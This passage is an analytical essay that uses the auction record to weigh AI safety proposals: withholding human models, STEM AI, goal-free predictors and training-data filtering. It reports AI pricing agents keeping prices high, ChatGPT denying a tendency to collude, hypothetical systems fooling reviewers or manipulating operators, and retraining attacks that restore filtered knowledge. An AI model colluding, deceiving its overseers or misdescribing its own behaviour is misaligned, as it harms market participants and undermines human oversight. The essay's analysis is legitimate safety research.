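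Fish and colleagues also report similar results in first-price auctions. Unlike the Q-learning programs, GPT-4 learned from vast amounts of human writing, which may include research papers on cartels and records of antitrust cases. Nobody can yet trace GPT-4's caution about price wars to particular texts.

Language models could also be useful for testing auction rules because of what they have learned about people. Plott had to pay students to try out the FCC's rules, and a designer could run many more trials if language models behaved like students. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) claims that auction formats rank in the same order with models as with people. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) has groups of three models bid in a sealed second-price auction and in a rising clock auction with the same winners and payments, much as Li did with people.

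*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) repeats several human experiments with language models, including one on first-price auctions in which 20 simulated buyers each bid against two computerised rivals. The models were better at predicting effects than at matching the spread of human choices. A test bed needs that spread, because a simulation that reproduced only typical behaviour could miss problems like Plott's price bubbles, which came from bidders who stayed in too long.

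The systems in these experiments started from very different information:

| System | What people supplied | Learned from human behaviour or writing? |
|---|---|---|
| Conitzer and Sandholm's search | Possible preferences, their likelihood and the goal | No |
| RegretNet | A formula for bidders' values | No |
| d'Eon and colleagues' bidders | Simplified rules and a model of bidders' values | Only through the value model, which drew on a real auction |
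| Q-learning programs | A list of possible prices or bids, and the results of each round | No |
| Fish and colleagues' pricing models | Instructions, costs and recent results | Yes |

### Rulebooks, private values and clients

In all the experiments with bidding and pricing programs, researchers had already turned the rules into code or a short description, so the experiments did not test whether software can read a long auction manual and spot an opportunity such as SpectrumCo's jump bid.

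These studies also provide little evidence about how well software can estimate values in a one-time sale. The researchers assigned values to the bidders in the auction experiments, and Fish and colleagues told the models what each unit cost. Companies in spectrum auctions must make their own estimates, which can be very rough.

The programs also did not have to persuade a client. Companies already delegate small decisions to software. Banchio and Skrzypacz note that advertisers commonly use automated tools to bid in auctions that last a fraction of a second, and Fish and colleagues report that Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI tools for pricing. An advertiser can switch off a tool that performs badly for a week, but a spectrum bidder can commit billions of dollars in a single sale. In 2024, d'Eon and colleagues did not expect any company to let a program bid unsupervised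 in a spectrum auction in the near future.

A client would also find it hard to check the advice. In October 2024, Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude with competitors. ChatGPT replied that it would not, although GPT-4 had kept prices above the competitive level in their experiments.

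## What the record implies for AI restricted to formal subjects

Some AI safety researchers have proposed building powerful systems with extensive knowledge of mathematics and science and as little knowledge as possible of people. Auctions are a useful test of that proposal because auction theory is mathematics. If bidders could profit from the theorems alone, a system confined to formal subjects could give its users an advantage over other people without any knowledge of them.

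### The case for leaving people out

Ramana Kumar, then a research scientist at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the case in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They use the term "human models" to include any information a system has about what people approve of, prefer or do. One example is a program trained to predict whether people would approve of a described outcome.

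Their main worry is about checking a system's work. Suppose a very capable system designs a city's transit network, and human reviewers judge the design before anyone builds it. If the system knows about transit but not about reviewers, a design that looks good probably is good. If it also knows what reviewers like, the design may only look good.

A hypothetical example shows the size of the effect. Suppose 100 of 1,000 possible designs are good, and reviewers approve 90 per cent of the good ones and 10 per cent of the bad ones. They approve 90 of each, so half the approved designs are good. If a system that understands the reviewers can get half the bad designs past them, they approve 450 bad ones, and only one in six approved designs is good.

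Leaving out human models does not remove this problem entirely. When reviewers reject a design, engineers adjust the system and try again, and over many attempts this also favours designs that fool the reviewers. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is much weaker because it acts only when engineers revise the system, not throughout the system's search for a design.

Their second argument is that a system that can predict people's mistakes can more easily hide what it is doing, break into computers or manipulate its operators.

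They also expect ordinary programming errors to do less harm. Suppose a mistake reverses the sign of a system's objective, so that it minimises what it should maximise. A system built to solve puzzles would then be a nuisance, but one with an accurate description of human preferences would work against them and could cause a catastrophe. If a system cares about human values, outsiders could also threaten the things it cares about.

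### What they doubt themselves

Kumar and Garrabrant do not call these arguments decisive, and they are unsure how anyone would use such a system. Being very good at proving theorems does not enable a system to identify which theorems would help people. Somebody has to turn a vague human aim into a precise problem, and that step is hard to automate without modelling people.

In auctions, paid experts turned the real problem into a formal one. This was sometimes easy, since a seller's aim to "maximise average revenue" is already a formula. Congress's several aims for the spectrum auctions were much harder to write down. Auctions are therefore a relatively favourable case for an AI restricted to formal subjects, but even there the formula can leave out part of what people want.

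The other doubt is about leakage, because even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever set it, and an auction rulebook contains much more. A withdrawal penalty suggests that bidders once bid high and then backed out. An activity rule suggests that they prefer to wait and let others reveal their prices. A fixed list of bid amounts suggests that somebody used the last digits to send messages. A system that had read only the FCC's rules could work out several tricks that bidders had tried.

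Kumar and Garrabrant suggest training AI systems in computer-generated environments, where they would learn less about people than they do from human writing and video. They accept that modelling people may still be the best way to do many tasks.

### Science and engineering only

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, later described a version called STEM AI. Developers would train it only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which inspect what a neural network is computing, to make sure it was not reasoning about anything else.

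Hubinger saw a gap in this plan, since a system that thinks only about permitted subjects might still build another system that does not. He also thought STEM AI could do little to help make later AI systems safe, because that work requires thinking about people. It might even make things worse by producing technology that speeds up AI development without making AI safer.

Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, objected that restricting AI to formal subjects gives up too much usefulness. He thinks of instructions as information that narrows down what a system might do. Each bit halves the possibilities, so picking one behavior out of 1,024 takes ten bits. He argues that the most useful systems will be those that take in the most bits about what people want, and that such systems will already understand people well. Developers who leave out that information will lose to competitors who include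 it, unless governments coordinate or one developer is far ahead.

In a later conversation with Garrabrant, Shah argued that the task matters more than the source of the training feedback, because physics requires little knowledge of people while sales and marketing require a lot. But he came to accept Garrabrant's point that supervising a system's reasoning as well as its results teaches it more about its supervisors. He also thought that a restricted system would be fairly safe if it were somewhat more capable than humans, but much less safe if it were far more capable, since a system with goals of its own would have a reason to learn about people and could do so quickly.

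Garrabrant's reasons had changed by then. He now stressed that overseers could more easily tell whether an AI was thinking about physics or about people than whether its thoughts about people were honest or manipulative.

### Systems without goals

Other researchers would let a system learn about people but give it no lasting goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a Scientist AI, which develops theories to explain what it observes and uses them to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. The design also gives it no awareness of its own situation.

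*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes how to train the predictor at the centre of such a system using only a fixed set of data and some starting assumptions. What happens after the predictor answers does not affect its later training, so training does not reward it for steering events. By contrast, each of the Q-learning programs that kept prices high learned from the profits that its own prices brought in.

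This design protects against a system that schemes on its own, but not against a user who wants to beat a competitor. In 2006, SpectrumCo could have asked such a predictor how likely its main rival was to quit if the price of the Northeast licences doubled. An honest answer would have been very valuable to SpectrumCo, and it would have drawn on knowledge about people and companies.

### Filtering what a system learns

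To keep a system ignorant of a subject, developers can remove that subject from its training data. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medicine, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping biology. A classifier marked the medical words and word fragments in the training text, and the models either weren't trained to predict them or never saw them.

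In their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, removing those fragments reduced medical ability to a level that an unfiltered model could reach with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents reduced it only to a level that an unfiltered model could reach with about 1/30. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and did no noticeably worse on other subjects. The effect grew with the size of the model, although 1.8 billion parameters is still small.

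In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. They then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times better than models with only the best existing post-training safeguards.

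They also found a weakness that matters more for auctions. They wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with each question. A further safeguard, which scrambles a model's processing of harmful material, prevented this, but no model withstood an attacker who both retrained it and supplied the abstracts. The questions were meant to be trivial for anyone with the abstract, so the test shows that the models could read, not that they could carry out a difficult project.

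Filtering information about how people think and choose out of training data would be harder than filtering out medicine, because it is in almost everything people write. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents but fails for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. A model can also learn from the little that filtering misses. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through them.

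Reviews published in August 2026 are cautious about data filtering in general. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that changing training data builds strong safeguards, but warns that experiments are expensive, error-prone and slow to give results. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved whether a model can develop unsafe abilities from data that passed a filter.

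Auction theory would be easier to filter out than knowledge of people, because it is contained in a small number of specialised books and papers. But a strong mathematical system could rederive much of it. The formula for the best reserve price takes a few lines to derive, and American hospitals arrived at an equivalent of deferred acceptance without a theorem.

A developer may not have to give everyone the same model. Some researchers concentrate the sensitive knowledge in a small part of a model during training so they can cut that part out later. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that this can produce a full model for trusted users and a limited one for everyone else.

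### The bidder as a thin model of a person

A system that had studied game theory would know something about people, even if it had never read a novel or a newspaper. The bidder in an auction model wants as much profit as possible, knows the rules, and expects its rivals to want the same. This is a simplified model of human behavior, and theorists had to assume it before they could prove any theorem about revenue.

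Garrabrant and Shah discussed almost this case when someone asked them whether decision theory should be allowed or forbidden. Garrabrant said reasoning about agents in general already worried him, though less than reasoning about humans. Shah thought a developer who restricted an AI this way should probably forbid general reasoning about agents. Following that advice would mean excluding game theory, and most of auction theory with it, from the system's mathematics. Garrabrant was unsure whether a system could do anything very powerful without thinking about agents.

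The thin model is sometimes good enough. It explains how Mannesmann and T-Mobil came to share the German spectrum in 1999. It does worse in laboratory second-price auctions, where it predicts that people will bid their true value but they bid more. It also leaves out the fixed budgets that SpectrumCo's forecast relied on.

### The reassuring reading

The arguments above, by Kumar, Garrabrant, Hubinger and Shah, do not rest on auctions. Kumar and Garrabrant worry mostly about a system manipulating the people who run it, while the auction record is about people using expert advice against one another. The conclusions below about restricted AI are therefore inferences from that record, and none of the four has proposed them.

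On an optimistic reading of the record, theorems gave nobody an advantage until somebody added the rules of a particular sale, data about it and an adviser who understood both. New Zealand's sale went badly despite a correct theorem, and Yahoo could not have used Myerson's formula without its own bidding records. Theorems are also public, so if they were enough, every company would have had the same advantage as SpectrumCo. On that reading, an AI system that knew only mathematics would lack the other knowledge needed for an advantage, and withholding that knowledge would protect the people on the other side of the market.

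The television station owners are a problem for this reassuring reading. To gain from holding some stations back from the incentive auction, they needed to know the rules on commonly owned stations and which stations would be hard to fit into the remaining channels. Neither fact is about psychology, and fitting stations into channels is a mathematical problem that a system restricted to science and engineering would be very good at. Withholding knowledge of people would have left this advantage in place. The reading holds up only if the system and its users also lack the rules and the technical data.

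### The worried reading

A pessimist can answer that nobody can withhold those things. A regulator has to publish its rules so that people can bid, and the FCC also published the bids that SpectrumCo's advisers used for their forecast. A user could paste both into a restricted system, much as O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models the missing abstracts. The user could then use the answer to bid, so the system would never have to understand or persuade a rival.

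On this view, the constraint was a shortage of experts who could apply the theorem to the market, and a strong mathematical system would make part of that expertise easy to obtain. This would harm sellers as well as rival bidders, because the seller loses when all the bidders in a first-price auction learn to bid below their values.

However, auction designers changed the rules after bidders exploited them. The FCC stopped bidders from hiding messages in the last digits of their bids, and after SpectrumCo's success it restricted jump bids and allowed package bids on one block. An advantage from clever bidding may therefore last for only one sale.

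This is only partly reassuring. SpectrumCo kept its cheap licences. The FCC could respond because it saw every bid and could rewrite the rules, but it sometimes failed to use that power. For example, it dropped dynamic reserve prices under pressure from investors. If many bidders used capable software, they might also find loopholes faster than a regulator could close them.

### The intermediate reading

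A third possibility is that the danger depends on which inputs the system and its users already have. The record of the forecasting method that served SpectrumCo well in 2006 supports this. The method overestimated prices in 2008, largely because Google was bidding only to secure the open-network rule. A restricted system given only the bids would have made the same mistake, but a user who followed industry news could have corrected it in one sentence.

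The weakness of this reading is that "it depends" fits almost any result. It becomes useful only if it names in advance which inputs a restriction would withhold:

| Input | Where it paid off | Does restricting the system withhold it? |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems | Yahoo's reserve prices | No |
| Published rules | Station owners holding back supply | Only until a user supplies them |
| Public bids | SpectrumCo's forecast in 2006 | Only until a user supplies them |
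| Private records | Google's changes to its advertising auctions | Yes, unless the user owns them |
| Facts about rivals | Seeing why Google was bidding in 2008 | From the system, but not from an informed user |
| Persuading a client or regulator | Investors' campaign against dynamic reserve prices | Partly, since a person can do the persuading |

The restriction protects best against an outsider who has neither private records nor industry contacts, and least against a large company that has both and lacks only the mathematics. Such a company can already hire an auction theorist, so the system would mainly save it time and money. The system might make the most difference to a bidder in between, such as a regional telephone company that knows its market but cannot afford Stanford economists.

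The intermediate reading fits the record better than the other two, but it gives developers less to act on. Developers decide what a system learns in training but have much less control over what users already know. They could refuse to help with live auctions, but a user can often disguise a bidding problem as an exercise about buyers A and B.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Auctions suit theory unusually well because the rules are written down, the prize is defined, and winners generally have to pay. Even so, NextWave went bankrupt owing billions for the licenses it had won. In most conflicts between companies, political factions or countries, nobody has agreed what moves are allowed, and a party that dislikes how things are going can walk away, lie about what it wants or start a different fight.

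A system that knows only formal subjects would have less to calculate with in a diplomatic crisis than in an auction, and understanding the people involved would probably matter more. But a crisis also has no FCC to change the rules once somebody finds a way to exploit them, and no deposit to forfeit for bluffing.

The advisers in the record were also human. Milgrom's stopping rule, for example, drew partly on what he had seen people do at charity auctions. Nobody has observed an auction adviser with exceptional mathematical ability and no experience of people, so we cannot tell from the record how much of the advisers' success came from mathematics and how much from ordinary knowledge of human behaviour. The Q-learning programs come closest to such an adviser, but they needed a simulated market to learn in.

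A restricted system could also give someone power through new technology, and its owner might then not need to outbid or outwit anyone. Hubinger thought that a system confined to science and engineering might produce inventions valuable enough to give their owner a decisive strategic advantage. Shah thought that people using a system without human models would have to come up with the plans themselves, perhaps by drawing on some powerful new technology.
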